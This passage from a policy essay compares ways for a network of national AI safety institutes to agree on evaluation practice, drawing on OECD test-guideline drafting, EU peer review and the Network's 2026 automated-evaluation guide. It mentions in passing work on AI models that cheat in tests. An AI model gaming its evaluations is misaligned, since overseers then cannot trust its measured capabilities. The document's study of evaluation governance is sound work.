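Member countries also do much of the drafting. For a Test Guideline, the country that leads the project works on the text with a group of experts. The Secretariat circulates drafts, collects comments and revises the text in consultation with the lead country. The Secretariat can play a larger part in guidance documents, which contain advice and do not oblige anyone to accept data. It proposed one such guide, to a test for harm to reproduction, and two consultants wrote it in close cooperation with the Secretariat and an expert group. The coordinators received that guide for comment three times in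 just over a year (OECD, 2026). For another guide, on reproductive toxicity more generally, the Secretariat itself prepared the final draft in February 2008 from comments on an earlier version, and the coordinators agreed to it that April (foreword to the revised edition, OECD, 2026). The Network's own best-practice document is also advice, so these guides are a closer precedent for it than the Test Guidelines.

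Countries usually have six to twelve weeks to comment. Each coordinator consults national experts and writes a position paper, which should give one national view but can list several if the experts disagree. If a country neither replies nor asks for more time, the Secretariat assumes it agrees. Industry, environmental and animal-protection groups can send their own papers, which the Secretariat passes to all the coordinators.

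When the comments reveal a serious disagreement, the Secretariat can call a small meeting of experts who speak only for themselves. Once agreement looks possible, it can arrange another meeting where the experts represent their countries. This order makes sense because scientists can change their minds more easily before they have a national position to defend. The report of the later meeting includes minority views.

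The coordinators try to reach consensus on the final text. It then goes through two higher committees to the OECD Council, which formally adopts it. Either the coordinators or the committee above them can stop a text. The Secretariat only helps draft it and has no vote at any stage.

Texts can go out of date, so members, the Commission and the Secretariat may propose changing or deleting them by the same route. The OECD announced 56 updates on one day in June 2025, according to the animal-protection coalition ICAPO (2025). Other texts last much longer. When the coordinators approved the general guide to reproductive toxicity in 2008, they agreed to revise it once new test methods were available. A targeted revision came out in 2026, following a 2025 update to one of those methods. The OECD's guide to validation dates from 2005 and is now under revision in light of 20 years' experience, according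 to ESTIV's *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026).

The OECD's part of the process takes one and a half to three years for a typical Test Guideline. Developers may replace an AI model several times in that time. The coordinators can speed up an urgent project by deciding in writing instead of waiting for the April meeting, but this doesn't shorten the scientific work. The OECD can also draw on more than 1,500 experts, while some institutes in the Network began with about a dozen staff. An office for the Network would therefore have to choose smaller questions and accept less evidence.

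### Proposals for the Network

The main proposals for organising the Network date from shortly before its first meeting in November 2024. The Network had no secretariat then, and the British and American institutes organised it with help from American government departments.

*Safer together* (2024), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, recommended a central office and compared three places to put it.

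| Where the office sits | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| It rotates among members, as in the G7 | Members share the work, no single one controls the agenda, and each host brings its own expertise | Priorities shift with each host, and knowledge gets lost in the handovers |
| It stays in one country, as with the World Bank | Long-term planning is easier, and the host already has buildings and contacts | Other members may suspect bias, and some may hold back |
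| An intergovernmental organisation, such as the UN or the OECD, hosts it | It has wider legitimacy, legal immunity, expert networks and a way to share costs | Procedures are slow, advanced AI may get less attention, and companies may find it harder to share models |

The dispute over British access to new models in September 2026 has made the choice of host more important. The US government was restricting Britain's access, so if the Network's office had been in London or Washington, its host would have been a party to the dispute. An intergovernmental host would not have restored Britain's access, but the office could have kept comparing methods without taking a side.

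The Future Society compares locations for a secretariat but says little about its authority. The tasks it lists are mostly convening work, such as organising meetings, supporting working groups, raising money and representing the Network abroad. The list also includes "standardising evaluations", which could involve drafting standards, but *Safer together* doesn't specify who would write them or who would approve them.

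Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a modest office staffed by representatives of the institutes. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent seats, and one to three other members would hold rotating seats. The office would arrange meetings, share advice on running an institute and help information flow. It would have no power to define best practice, and they did not want it to become an "independent power center" at this early stage. They suggested that a more institutionalised Network might one day have a clearing house for information, which would be closer to an office that compares national submissions.

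Countries with an established institute would be core members, with votes, access to everything the Network shares, and a duty to keep it secure. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. This would let the Network grow without slowing down its most capable members. However, associates would have no vote on a common text, even though small or new institutes need such guidance most. CSIS noted in 2024 that Kenya and Australia had not clearly said whether they would set up institutes, so they might have become associates.

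CSIS described the Network as having no leader and working by consensus or opting in, because nobody had chosen anything else. It warned that consensus, though it builds goodwill, makes it hard to act, and that a rotating leader can be ineffectual. It did not propose a drafting office, but recommended giving a greater say to members who contribute more money, staff and expertise. That would probably put the British and American institutes in charge instead of a common staff.

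Two proposals from 2026 would involve bodies outside the Network. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link the institutes' work with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 researchers. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) argues that the two could jointly define what to measure and how. This could make the definitions more widely acceptable, though she doesn't say who would make the final decision. In an October open letter, about 400 scientists went much further, calling for an international body that would itself set standards for containing advanced models with hacking abilities, according to Report.az. Such a body would have more authority than any office in the 2024 proposals, but its standards would cover how companies secure their models rather than how the institutes test them.

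Most proposals therefore go no further than convening the institutes or comparing their work. This is understandable, since governments had only just set up their institutes and were unlikely to want to hand control of their methods to someone else. The OECD's procedure suggests that they could accept a drafting office without giving up that control, as long as they kept the final vote.

### What members would gain from a drafting office

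A drafting office could help institutes that need a common protocol but each prefer their own, like A and B in the earlier example. If the text comes from an office that belongs to neither, both can give way without losing to the other. A common text also leaves much less to reconcile. Ten national guides make 45 pairs, and the two guides in any pair may contradict each other. With a common text, each institute only has to compare its own practice with one document.

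A company that follows an OECD Test Guideline knows that other countries must accept its data, but an institute in the Network gets no such reward for following a common guide. The Future Society hoped that the institutes would recognise one another's evaluations, so that developers would not have to repeat tests. Until they do, members will follow the office's text only if they find it useful.

A common office can also settle who does tedious work, such as writing guidance or building the multilingual test set in the earlier example. If the ten members share the test set's cost of 4 equally, each pays 0.4 for something worth 1. A member may still be tempted to let the others pay, but it would have to refuse openly to contribute instead of quietly doing less on every project. Adan and colleagues suggested starting with voluntary contributions and perhaps later using a formula based on the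 size of each economy.

Permanent staff would also remember why the members chose a rule. An evaluator who joins in 2029 may want to know whether anybody tried keeping only 10% of the questions for the final run, and what happened. If the people who discussed it have moved on and the coordinating role has passed to another country, there may be nobody to ask. According to its work plan (OECD, 2024), the OECD keeps every project under one identification number until it is complete. This makes the project's history much easier to find.

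For a small institute, the main attraction of a secretariat is that it saves time. A conscientious participant in peer review reads the other nine institutes' submissions. At half a day each, that takes four and a half days per topic, which a team of five can't often spare. With a secretariat, the same team fills in one template and reads one draft, though somebody has to pay the people who read all ten submissions. The team still has to find time for the draft, and if the Network copied the OECD's rule on silence, an institute too busy to comment would count as agreeing. A text could then look unanimous when only the large members had read it, so the secretariat should at least phone institutes that don't reply.

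Developers would have one place to ask what the institutes regard as proper elicitation. If the Network followed the OECD's practice, developers would also comment on drafts in writing, and every member would see the comments. That might ease the worry that institutes are too close to industry, since other members can't easily tell what a company has told one institute in private.

The secretariat probably could not handle the models themselves. Adan and colleagues advised against giving the whole Network access to unreleased models for the time being. Companies' technical information is sensitive, some members may have weaker security, and companies may want to choose which institutes they deal with. The secretariat would be better suited to questions about method, which don't require access to unreleased models.

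### The same elicitation task, with an office in charge

This example is also invented, and the Network has no such procedure. The example uses the same ten institutes, problem and nine-month period as the peer-review cycle, and the heads of the institutes keep the final vote.

| Month | Who acts | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| January | Office | A template and a call for submissions |
| February–March | Each institute | An account of how it elicits and how much it gained |
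| April | Office | Questions, corrections and a few repeated tests |
| May | Office | A comparison of the ten submissions |
| June | Office | A draft rule with reasons |
| July to mid-August | Institutes and developers | Written comments |
| Late August | Office | A revised draft and a reply to each comment |
| September | Heads of the ten institutes | Adoption, or a request for changes |

The office might borrow its template from the United States, where a task group in NIST's AI consortium is to develop standard templates for documenting AI tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). Borrowing would save time, but it would add to the American institute's existing influence over the Network's guidance, because institutes tend to report what a template has fields for.

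All ten institutes use a model that anyone can download. Each institute enters on the template how many questions its test set has, how it divided them, and how many staff-days it spent improving the prompt. It saves its prompt at several stages and, at the end, scores all the saved versions on questions it did not use for tuning.

In April the office finds that an institute counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, and asks it for the average success rate across single attempts. It also picks two submissions at random and reruns their final prompts on fresh questions. An office without evaluators could not make these checks and would have to trust its members' submissions, which was the weakness of the EU's workplace-safety agency in Bilbao.

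The comparison then contains something that an institute with five testers could not have found out from its own work.

| Staff-days spent tuning | Institutes that went this far | Their average gain since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 12 points |
| 5 | 8 | 6 points |
| 10 | 5 | 3 points |
| 20 | 2 | 1 point |

Most of the gain from tuning comes early, so the office drafts a rule that an institute should spend at least five staff-days on it, state how many it spent, and explain why if it spent fewer. A small institute then has a reasonable minimum without running a 20-day experiment.

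The office has to be careful with the last row. Suppose each of the two institutes scored 200 questions, and the old and new prompts gave different results on 10% of them. The standard error of the average gain is then about 1.6 points, so the true gain from the extra ten days could be zero or four points. The institutes that continued may also have done so because their scores were still rising, in which case the others would have gained less from continuing. The office cannot correct for this selection effect from the submissions, but it could ask some of the institutes that stopped early to continue next time.

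A minimum number of days is a crude rule, since a clever team may need only one. The OECD faced a similar difficulty when several laboratory methods could measure the same effect. Some of its Test Guidelines now cover a group of similar methods, each of which must meet set performance targets on the same reference chemicals. For elicitation, the office could supply a reference model trained to do well only when prompted in a certain way. If the office knows the model can solve 80% of the tasks, it could accept any method that gets the score above, say, 75%, however long it takes. It would have to keep changing the model, because a method that finds one effective way of prompting may miss another.

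The institute with only 40 questions in its language explains in its submission why it keeps most of them for the final run. Of the two others with fewer than 100 questions, one follows the usual split and the other keeps none back. The office rejects keeping none back but accepts the first institute's reasoning, and drafts an exception that lets others with small test sets do the same.

During the comment period, another institute raises the same objection as in the peer review, that this leaves too few questions for tuning. The office can't settle it from the submissions, because nobody has tried both splits on the same questions. It can drop the exception, keep it with a warning, or arrange a trial and miss the September deadline. In the peer review, the idea of rotating the questions came from somebody trying out the host's method. None of the ten submissions contains it, so the office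 will probably miss it unless one of its staff or a commenter thinks of it.

In September the heads adopt the five-day minimum and the exception, with a warning that the exception needs testing. The members have a finished text, which the peer review might not have produced if the host and its critics had only repeated themselves. However, no institute has had to defend its practice in front of the others or say what it will change. The office can make up for some of this by asking in next January's template whether each institute followed the new rule and, if not, why.

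## Does peer review change what members do?

Under a central secretariat, institutes don't have to defend their practices to one another. That is a loss only if being questioned changes what members do. EU governments have questioned one another in this way since 1997, so their record is the obvious place to look for evidence.

### The Lisbon targets

Critics usually start with the targets the EU missed. In its *Lisbon Strategy evaluation document* (2010), the European Commission concedes that the EU would miss both of its main targets for 2010, which were to have 70% of working-age people in work and to spend 3% of GDP on research and development. EU leaders added the research target in 2002. The figures below are for 2008, before the financial crisis destroyed millions of jobs.

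| | 2008 | Target for 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| People in work | 65.9% | 70% |
| Women in work | 59.1% | 60% |
| People aged 55 to 64 in work | 45.6% | 50% |
| Research spending, share of GDP | 1.9% | 3% |

The EU's employment rate started at 62% in 2000 and rose about halfway to its target. Research spending started at 1.82% of GDP and rose about 7% of the way to its target.

These numbers are weaker evidence about peer review than they seem. Questions from colleagues can affect employment only if a government changes a policy after the review and the change works. Between 2000 and 2007, 20 of the 27 governments did raise the share of their budgets that went to research. But governments could not reach the target their ministers had agreed on by themselves. Companies also had to invest more, which the European Commission named as the main remaining challenge.

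It is also unclear what would have happened without the reviews. If employment would have risen to 64% anyway, the method added two points, even though the EU missed its target. If it would have reached 67%, the method did harm. The EU average can't show which is true, because every member took part, leaving no control group. Over the same decade, the EU also grew from 15 members to 27 and the economy went through two downturns, which makes the effect of the reviews harder to isolate.

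The European Commission gave three reasons for thinking that reforms had helped. Unemployment fell by 28% between 2005 and 2008, wages did not surge as they normally do in a boom, and employment had been rising for too long for the business cycle to explain all of the increase. These are decent arguments that labour markets had changed, but they don't show that peer review was the cause. Employment had been improving since the mid-1990s, before the first guidelines, and governments had many reasons of their own to want more people in work. The EU also earmarked about €228 billion of regional funding for Lisbon priorities from 2007 to 2013, so governments may have reformed for the money. The Commission was also assessing a programme it had helped to run.

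A fairer test is a promise that governments could keep by their own efforts, such as the six-month promise to unemployed young people, which the EU later shortened to four months. In 2010, after more than a decade of guidelines, reports and reviews, many governments still weren't keeping the promise. They might have done less without the reviews, but the reviews weren't enough to make them keep it.

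### What the evaluations found

The High Level Group's *Facing the challenge* (2004), usually called the Kok report, gives the best-known verdict on the Open Method, concluding that it "has fallen far short of expectations". It adds that "little or nothing happens" if governments don't willingly compare themselves with one another. EU leaders had asked for an independent review of the Lisbon strategy, and the Commission set up a group of 13 under Wim Kok, a former Dutch prime minister, that included company heads, trade union leaders, politicians and an economist.

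People who quote that line often leave out the next finding of Kok's High Level Group, that binding EU law had disappointed as well. Only five countries had beaten the target for turning the EU's single-market directives into national law, and many of the laws governments did pass departed from the directives or were needlessly complicated. The group thought both methods depended on political will. This weakens the usual inference that the Open Method failed because it had no sanctions, although the group was offering a judgment and had no way to separate the effect of lacking sanctions from that of lacking political will.

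Academic research has not settled the matter either. Citi and Rhodes sorted the enormous literature into four kinds, including one that "extols" the virtues of the new methods and another that criticises the claims made for them. The lawyer Hatzopoulos (2007) noted that most writers had no solid evidence by which to judge the open method of coordination. Of the empirical studies published by then, some wholly discredited it as a way of pursuing common policies and others found indirect effects. Hatzopoulos himself saw no visible effects in the short term, but he describes his article, *Why the Open Method of Coordination (OMC) is bad for you* (2006), as an attempt "to provoke, rather than to prove", and admits to overstretching some of its arguments.

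The most useful summary is probably *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination* (2010), in which the political scientists Susana Borrás and Claudio Radaelli reviewed the research for the Swedish institute SIEPS. They looked for effects on national policy, the ideas behind EU policy, EU law, and who takes part in governing. The record was mixed, and they traced most of the problems to a mismatch between what governments wanted from the method and the tools they used. They found that targets, prescriptions and monitoring from above had hindered experiments.

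That finding conflicts with the recommendation from Kok's group that the Commission publish an annual league table of all 25 countries, praising the best and castigating the worst. The table might well push a lagging government to act. But a government that expects to be castigated has a reason to stick to safe policies and hide the ones that didn't work, so the others can't learn from its mistakes. That would prevent the learning from diversity that Sabel and Zeitlin hoped for. It's therefore hard for an organisation to get much pressure and much learning from the same review meeting.

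The method did better as a way of learning. A 2008 evaluation of its use in research policy, which the European Commission cites, found that it had been useful for learning but had produced little coordination. By 2010, more than half of the member states had adopted innovation vouchers, which small firms can spend on outside research help. In December 2007, EU leaders endorsed common principles on "flexicurity", the idea that governments should protect workers as they move between jobs instead of protecting the jobs. Most governments then developed, or began to develop, plans based on it. EU leaders also set a target of one week for starting a company, and the average fell to eight days.

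*The Career of the Open Method of Coordination* (2010), a study of the employment strategy and the Lisbon agenda, similarly argues that the method accomplished more than people often realise. It attributes the method's apparent weakness to a "soft-law dilemma", in which the method needs a steady supply of new topics to stay on the EU's agenda but also enough stability for governments to carry out what they have already agreed.

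Questioning by peers explains less of this change than defenders of peer review would like. Governments can adopt vouchers because a neighbour's scheme worked, because everyone else has one, or because there is EU money for them. With flexicurity, they mostly took the easier half, loosening the rules for new workers and leaving existing contracts alone. Kröger (2009), in *The Open Method of Coordination*, questions whether the method leads to learning at all, whether by officials, organisations or countries. Learning at one level may not spread to the others, since an official may come home from a review convinced and then fail to persuade a finance minister.

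The European Commission observed that learning seemed to go best when there was a clear, measurable goal, such as cutting paperwork by 25%, and when it involved both technical experts, who could adapt a policy, and politicians, who could get it adopted. This comes from one organisation's experience and nobody seems to have tested it, but it fits the institutes well. Evaluators can judge whether a way of finding prompts will work in their own institute, but someone else usually has to pay for it.

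### How reviews go wrong

The most common failure is that members write a report and do nothing more. The European Commission concluded that most governments had used the Open Method to report on policy rather than to develop it. Some wrote ambitious national programmes, while others described vaguely what they were already doing. *The Open Method of Coordination as a 'two-level game'* adds that governments try to influence the common objectives before any reporting begins, then pick out the ones that suit them at home. A government that had already decided to restrict early retirement could lobby for an EU objective on this, report that it was meeting the objective, and tell angry voters that the EU had asked for the restrictions.

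Some governments used the EU's recommendations to build support at home for reforms that would otherwise have stalled. Several used the national programmes to bring ministries and local legislators together, often for the first time. In these cases the method had a real effect, though mainly on governments that were already willing to reform.

Institutes will be tempted to write flattering reports too, but they are easier to catch because their peers can rerun the prompts on any model that everyone can download. The temptation will be strongest when nobody can check a report, such as when only one institute has had access to the model. Peers should presumably give such reports less weight.

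By 2004 the Lisbon strategy had more than a hundred indicators, so many that almost every country was likely to come first on something, as Kok's High Level Group pointed out. In a rough calculation where 25 equally good countries compete on 100 indicators and luck decides each winner, a given country has only a 2% chance of winning none (0.96¹⁰⁰). With the 14 indicators the group preferred, the chance is 56%. Real indicators overlap, so fewer countries would come first than this suggests, but a longer list still gives each country more chances to come first.

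The institutes could easily make the same mistake. There are hundreds of test sets, and an institute that elicits badly on most of them will still do well on a few, so the institutes should choose a small number in advance. The EU also had the opposite problem. One target had to fit countries with very different starting points, and some had met it before they began while others had no realistic chance. This is less of a worry for the institutes because, although they also start from different places, a score on a common model at a given cost means much the same in each of them.

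Reviewers are often too polite. The European Commission admitted that some recommendations to individual countries were too vague to identify the real problem. The country under review also has to agree to the conclusions, which probably makes this worse. A deeper reason is that reviewers expect to meet again. That expectation made sharing warnings worthwhile in the earlier example, but it can also keep reviewers quiet. If I review your report this year and you review mine next year, we may both do better by being nice.

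This failure would probably carry over to the Network, and might be worse there. The Network has only ten members, so the same few evaluators would keep meeting. A small institute that hopes to borrow staff or learn about a restricted model from the British or American institute will hesitate to write that the larger institute's methods are poor. Having peers run tests instead of offering opinions would help, because diplomatic wording can hide a weak argument more easily than it can hide a ten-point difference in scores.

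**Only officials take part.** The High Level Group complained that national parliaments and citizens were too little involved in the process, so governments felt less pressure than they should have. Six years later the European Commission found that many governments still involved regional authorities, unions and employers only occasionally, and that the public hardly knew the strategy existed. A bad review puts little pressure on a government when people at home haven't heard of it. Officials also prepared the leaders' summits so thoroughly that little was left to discuss.

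The institutes want a meeting of specialists for questions of method, such as how many test questions to keep back for the final run. Few citizens have views on such questions. But if a review concludes that an institute needs more staff or better access to models, its evaluators cannot grant themselves either, so whoever controls the institute's budget would have to see the conclusions.

The lack of parliamentary control raises a different worry, about legitimacy. Cram (2011) argued that methods like the Open Method can strengthen unelected institutions and let governments get around sceptical voters, and so might weaken democracy in the EU. The European Parliament, which has no automatic role in the method, was harsher. *Soft Coordination, Soft Parliament* (Prinz, 2008) reports that in 2007 Parliament used the words "ambiguous and pernicious" and "legally dubious" in criticising soft law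 and the method. Parliament had its own interest in the matter, but the worry is reasonable when officials are settling how long people should work before they get a pension.

It applies much less to the institutes as long as they discuss only how to measure what a model can do. It would apply if they began to agree on how much danger is acceptable, which is a choice for elected governments. The boundary is not always clear, because a decision about which abilities to test for is partly a decision about which dangers matter. Kröger also doubts that the Open Method is a neutral tool, and the Lisbon strategy never lost its image as an agenda for business. A common testing agenda could likewise favour the concerns of the members who drafted it.

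A member that does nothing still faces no consequences, which matters most for work that mainly helps others. The EU's experience with this problem is discouraging, and its most recent example concerns AI.

### The AI plans that nobody reviewed

The Commission adopted a coordinated plan on AI in December 2018 and a second one in 2021. The plans aimed to increase investment in AI research and the use of AI by businesses, but they placed no binding duties on member states. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) identifies the Open Method as the procedure behind them. The method has therefore been used on AI policy, but for spending rather than for testing models.

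The auditors checked the Commission's documents, interviewed its officials and surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, 20 of which replied. They also interviewed the Belgian, Finnish and Spanish authorities. They concluded that the Commission's coordination with the member states had "limited effects".

The 2018 plan encouraged every government to publish a national AI strategy by June 2019. Ten did, five of them before the plan existed. Four governments still had no strategy in mid-2023. Only nine of the 20 authorities that replied said their governments had set multi-year spending targets, and the Commission couldn't say how much each country would contribute to the EU's total.

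The review part of the method barely took place. The only body coordinating the plans was a group of national experts, which had no high-level mandate or terms of reference. The Council of the EU did not follow up on the group's work, and the Commission consulted the group mainly when preparing the plans and its own later measures. Neither the group nor the Commission carried out the annual reviews promised in the first plan. The Commission wrote only one internal report, in 2022, covering some of its own actions but not the recommendations to governments.

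The Commission's research centre published three comparisons of the national strategies between 2020 and 2022. In principle, these gave the experts what they needed to question one another. One comparison showed that some countries had chosen to support sectors that did not match the EU's priorities. According to the European Court of Auditors, nobody followed up on this, and the Commission then stopped the monitoring.

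In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) said that the plan had evidently succeeded, since 23 countries had adopted national strategies, even if some were late. It added that it had set up an expert group on AI in 2022, had begun developing better monitoring with the OECD in 2023, and would use its new AI Office to intensify coordination. The number of strategies is correct, but some came before the plan, AI was becoming a priority for governments everywhere, and adopting a strategy does not mean carrying it out. The Council of the EU agreed with the auditors that AI research projects needed measurable targets, but warned against extra burdens on those who would have to report on them.

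Under its AI plans, the EU aimed to attract €20 billion of AI investment between 2018 and 2020. It beat that target, but its investment gap with the United States more than doubled over the same period. Judging coordination by its targets would make the AI plans a success and the employment strategy a failure, and both conclusions are doubtful.

The members hardly reviewed one another, so the AI plans are not fair proof that peer review doesn't work. The audit does show how easily reviews can disappear when nobody is responsible for them. Goals and strategies are pleasant to announce, but annual reviews take time, produce awkward findings and can be dropped without anyone noticing. I would expect the same at institutes with a few dozen staff and a new model to test every few weeks.

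### Voluntary and scheduled reviews in cybersecurity

EU cybersecurity law has two ways to ensure that reviews take place, or at least make them possible. The first is in the NIS2 Directive, which sets security duties for important organisations such as energy suppliers and hospitals. The directive's text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 19 Peer reviews*, provides for cybersecurity experts to review how member states are doing, so that states can learn from one another and build trust. Participation is voluntary. A group of national representatives had until 17 January 2025 to settle the method, with help from the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

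The country under review has some protections. It can ask the experts to look at specific issues and can assess itself beforehand, and the Commission and ENISA attend only as observers. Limiting them to observing might ease the fear of self-incrimination that troubled the workplace-safety agency in Bilbao. The group must also report on what it learns from the reviews, and the European Parliament receives the report (Article 14, in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*). This gives Parliament a larger role than it had under the Open Method.

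It is unclear how many countries have volunteered, so the scheme is not yet evidence for or against voluntary review. The obvious risk is that the countries with the best security will volunteer and those that most need advice will not.

The second approach relies less on goodwill. Under a separate law, the Cybersecurity Act, national authorities that oversee security certificates for digital products must undergo review on a fixed timetable. Six reviews are due each year from 2026 to 2030, and each authority is reviewed again five years later, according to ENISA's *The concept of Peer Reviews*. The authorities in Sweden, Belgium, Slovakia, Germany, Malta and Czechia must be reviewed first, by the end of 2026. Under the regulation published on EUR-Lex, an authority can ask for a delay only in exceptional circumstances, such as an unexpected staff shortage.

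A timetable stops members from choosing whether to be reviewed and makes a missed review visible, which would have helped with the AI plans. It does not make reviewers braver or oblige anyone to act on their advice. The ten institutes could adopt a timetable without a treaty. Two reviews a year would cover each institute every five years, which is slow for a field that changes this fast. Five a year would cover each one every two years, but a team of a dozen people might have to help with several other reviews between its own.

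### A test the institutes could run

A timetable also creates a comparison group, which the EU's employment reviews lacked. In 2027 researchers will be able to compare certification authorities that have had a review with those still waiting for one. The comparison won't be perfect, because authorities reviewed later can read about the early reviews and prepare.

The institutes could test the effect of peer review more carefully by drawing lots to decide who is reviewed first. Suppose five have their elicitation reviewed in the spring and the other five wait until the autumn. Before the spring reviews and again in the summer, all ten try to get the highest score they can from a model that anyone can download, on questions they have not seen. If the reviewed institutes improve more than the others, the reviews probably helped.

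With only ten institutes, the test would detect the reviews' effect only if it were large. If institutes' improvements typically vary by about four points for reasons unrelated to the reviews, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The reviewed group would then have to gain about six points more than the other to rule out chance with the usual 95% confidence. Using several models would reduce some of the noise. The institutes would also have to keep the findings of the spring reviews to themselves until the summer test, which is awkward because the network exists to share them.

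## Can a central office define best practice well?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of central drafting either. The evidence comes from cases where an office turned information about governments into common scores or guidance. This approach has four risks. Members may send the office flattering accounts of themselves, the best-equipped member may shape most of the text, members may cut whatever anyone objects to, or they may finish too late. The Network's July 2026 guide to automated evaluation is evidence on the last three, because Britain led the drafting and the members worked much as they would with a drafting office.

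### When members assess themselves

In public health, researchers can compare what governments report with what outsiders find. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, governments rate their own ability to detect and contain an outbreak each year and report the scores to the World Health Organization. Since 2016, a country has also been able to invite foreign experts to assess that ability with its officials. In *Measuring Global Health Security* (2018), Feng-Jen Tsai and Rebecca Katz found that countries generally rated themselves higher than the visiting experts did.

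The gap could exist even if every government answered honestly. The two exercises used different questions and scales, and they didn't always take place in the same year. An official may also sincerely believe that her country's laboratories work well because she has never seen better ones. Evaluators have the same difficulty with elicitation. A team that raises a model's score by 10 points will probably report that its method works, without knowing that another institute's method would have raised it by 25.

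Institutes that overstate their own results do less damage if they all overstate by the same amount. Suppose institute A's method brings out 70% of what a model can do, and institute B's brings out 60%. If both overstate their results by ten points, the office still prefers A's method. If A overstates by five points and B by 20, the office sees 75% and 80% and recommends B's method to everyone, so A loses influence by being more honest.

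Rerunning the submitted prompts would expose the difference but, as in peer review, only on models that the office can obtain.

### Pressure on the office

Another way to avoid flattering submissions is to get the information from sources other than governments. The World Bank relied mainly on surveys of local lawyers, accountants and other specialists for *Doing Business*, its yearly ranking of about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. *Doing Business* shows what can happen inside a central office, though it was not an example of the central-secretariat model, which uses national submissions.

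The bank ended the ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. A law firm that investigated for the bank reported that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders, while the bank was asking its member governments for more capital. The changes put China 78th instead of 85th. Kristalina Georgieva, one of those leaders, rejected the findings about her.

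Independent data did not protect the ranking, because the office still answered to people who needed a member's goodwill. An office for the Network might face the same problem. Britain, the current Coordinator, needs American goodwill to see new models, so a British official might hesitate to call an American method poor.

The pressure would probably be worse if the office also ranked the institutes. A minister may well complain about a fall of several places in the ranking, but is unlikely to complain about technical guidance, such as how many questions to keep back for a final run. Ranking members would therefore put the office's work on guidance at risk.

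### How the members produced their guide

The American institute hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025. On 30 January 2026, its parent agency released the institute's draft guidance on automated tests, NIST AI 800-2. Two weeks later the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. UK AISI announced that Britain would lead work to turn these into more detailed guidance, which was complete by July.

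Some of it comes straight from the February list. The passage on stating a purpose repeats the earlier wording almost exactly. Much of the rest draws on what individual members had already published:

| Member | What the guide takes from it |
|---|---|
| US | The draft AI 800-2, which the text mentions ten times, and work on models that cheat in tests |
| UK | The three-way split of questions, advice on elicitation and scoring, and software for running tests |
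| Singapore | A starter kit for testing applications, cited three times, and another software tool |
| EU | A footnote on what its code of practice requires of evaluations |

The British and American institutes also wrote a joint paper on reading logs, which the guide cites. The bibliography lists no publication by a government body from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya or South Korea. Citations are an imperfect measure of influence, since those members may have debated the draft line by line in meetings, and their staff may have co-written some of the academic papers in the bibliography. But members that had already published their methods had more to offer a drafter.

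The recommendations are mostly sensible and quite concrete. Apart from the rules on elicitation and scoring, NAAIMES advises evaluators to label each version of a test, so that anyone can trace a score to the code that produced it, and to turn off internet access unless the test needs it. It also advises them to compare the scores from their first small trial with those the developer has published, because a large gap can reveal that they are testing a degraded version of the model.

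The members also warn that automated grading can push testers towards abilities that are easy to score automatically. An institute that wants to know whether a model gives good scientific advice might end up measuring whether it can answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

The guide is for outside testers, so the members were agreeing on rules for other people, which is easier than agreeing on rules for their own staff. The guide shows that ten institutes can approve a common text, but not that any of them has changed its own practice.

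### The American outline

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the three stages of an evaluation that its draft covers. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a public comment from researchers at Princeton University, includes the draft's numbered practices. The Network's members closely followed the order of these American practices in their own table of contents.

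| Stage in the American draft | Practices | The Network's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing objectives and test sets | 1.1 and 1.2 | Two sections in the same order |
| Implementing and running the evaluation | 2.1 to 2.4 | Four sections, from the protocol to debugging, with much more on elicitation |
| Analysing and reporting results | 3.1 to 3.3 | No section |

The American draft also has four principles for designing a protocol: comparability, external validity (whether results hold outside the test), cost control and performance optimisation. The Network kept the first three as principles, but renamed the fourth "capability elicitation" and gave it its own section, which relies heavily on British work. So the members changed the American text where another well-equipped institute had something to add.

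This is a reasonable way to write a guide. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. An office that ignored that experience to treat all ten members equally would write worse guidance. But the experience also comes with a particular point of view, since NIST attributes the draft's practices partly to the institute's work with leading American AI organisations.

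The institute has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its mandate makes the dependence more awkward. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's tasks include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI [super intelligence] standards". A rule on what developers must disclose, or on when a foreign model counts as unsafe, could easily serve that aim, but it's hard to see how keeping tuning questions separate from final ones would.

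References to another body's text also create a version control problem. The Network's links lead to the January draft. If NIST revises the draft and the Network doesn't update its links, readers will follow outdated advice. If the Network does update them, the other nine members will in effect have adopted American changes they may never have discussed. A drafting office could avoid both outcomes by copying the passages it needs into the common text and asking members to approve any later change.

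Defenders of the process can point out that anyone could comment on the American draft for 60 days, including people who use evaluation reports without running tests themselves. Civil-rights organisations submitted a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Many intergovernmental texts are drafted less openly.

The Princeton comment shows how much an outsider could contribute. The researchers had evaluated 14 models in more than 500 runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They gave the example of an AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time. Two agents with that same average could differ in reliability. One might always fail the same three tasks in ten, so its user could learn to avoid them, while the other might fail different tasks on each run. If each agent ran every task five times, the first would solve 70% of the tasks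 on all five runs, and the second would solve only about 17% (0.7⁵) on all five if its failures were independent.

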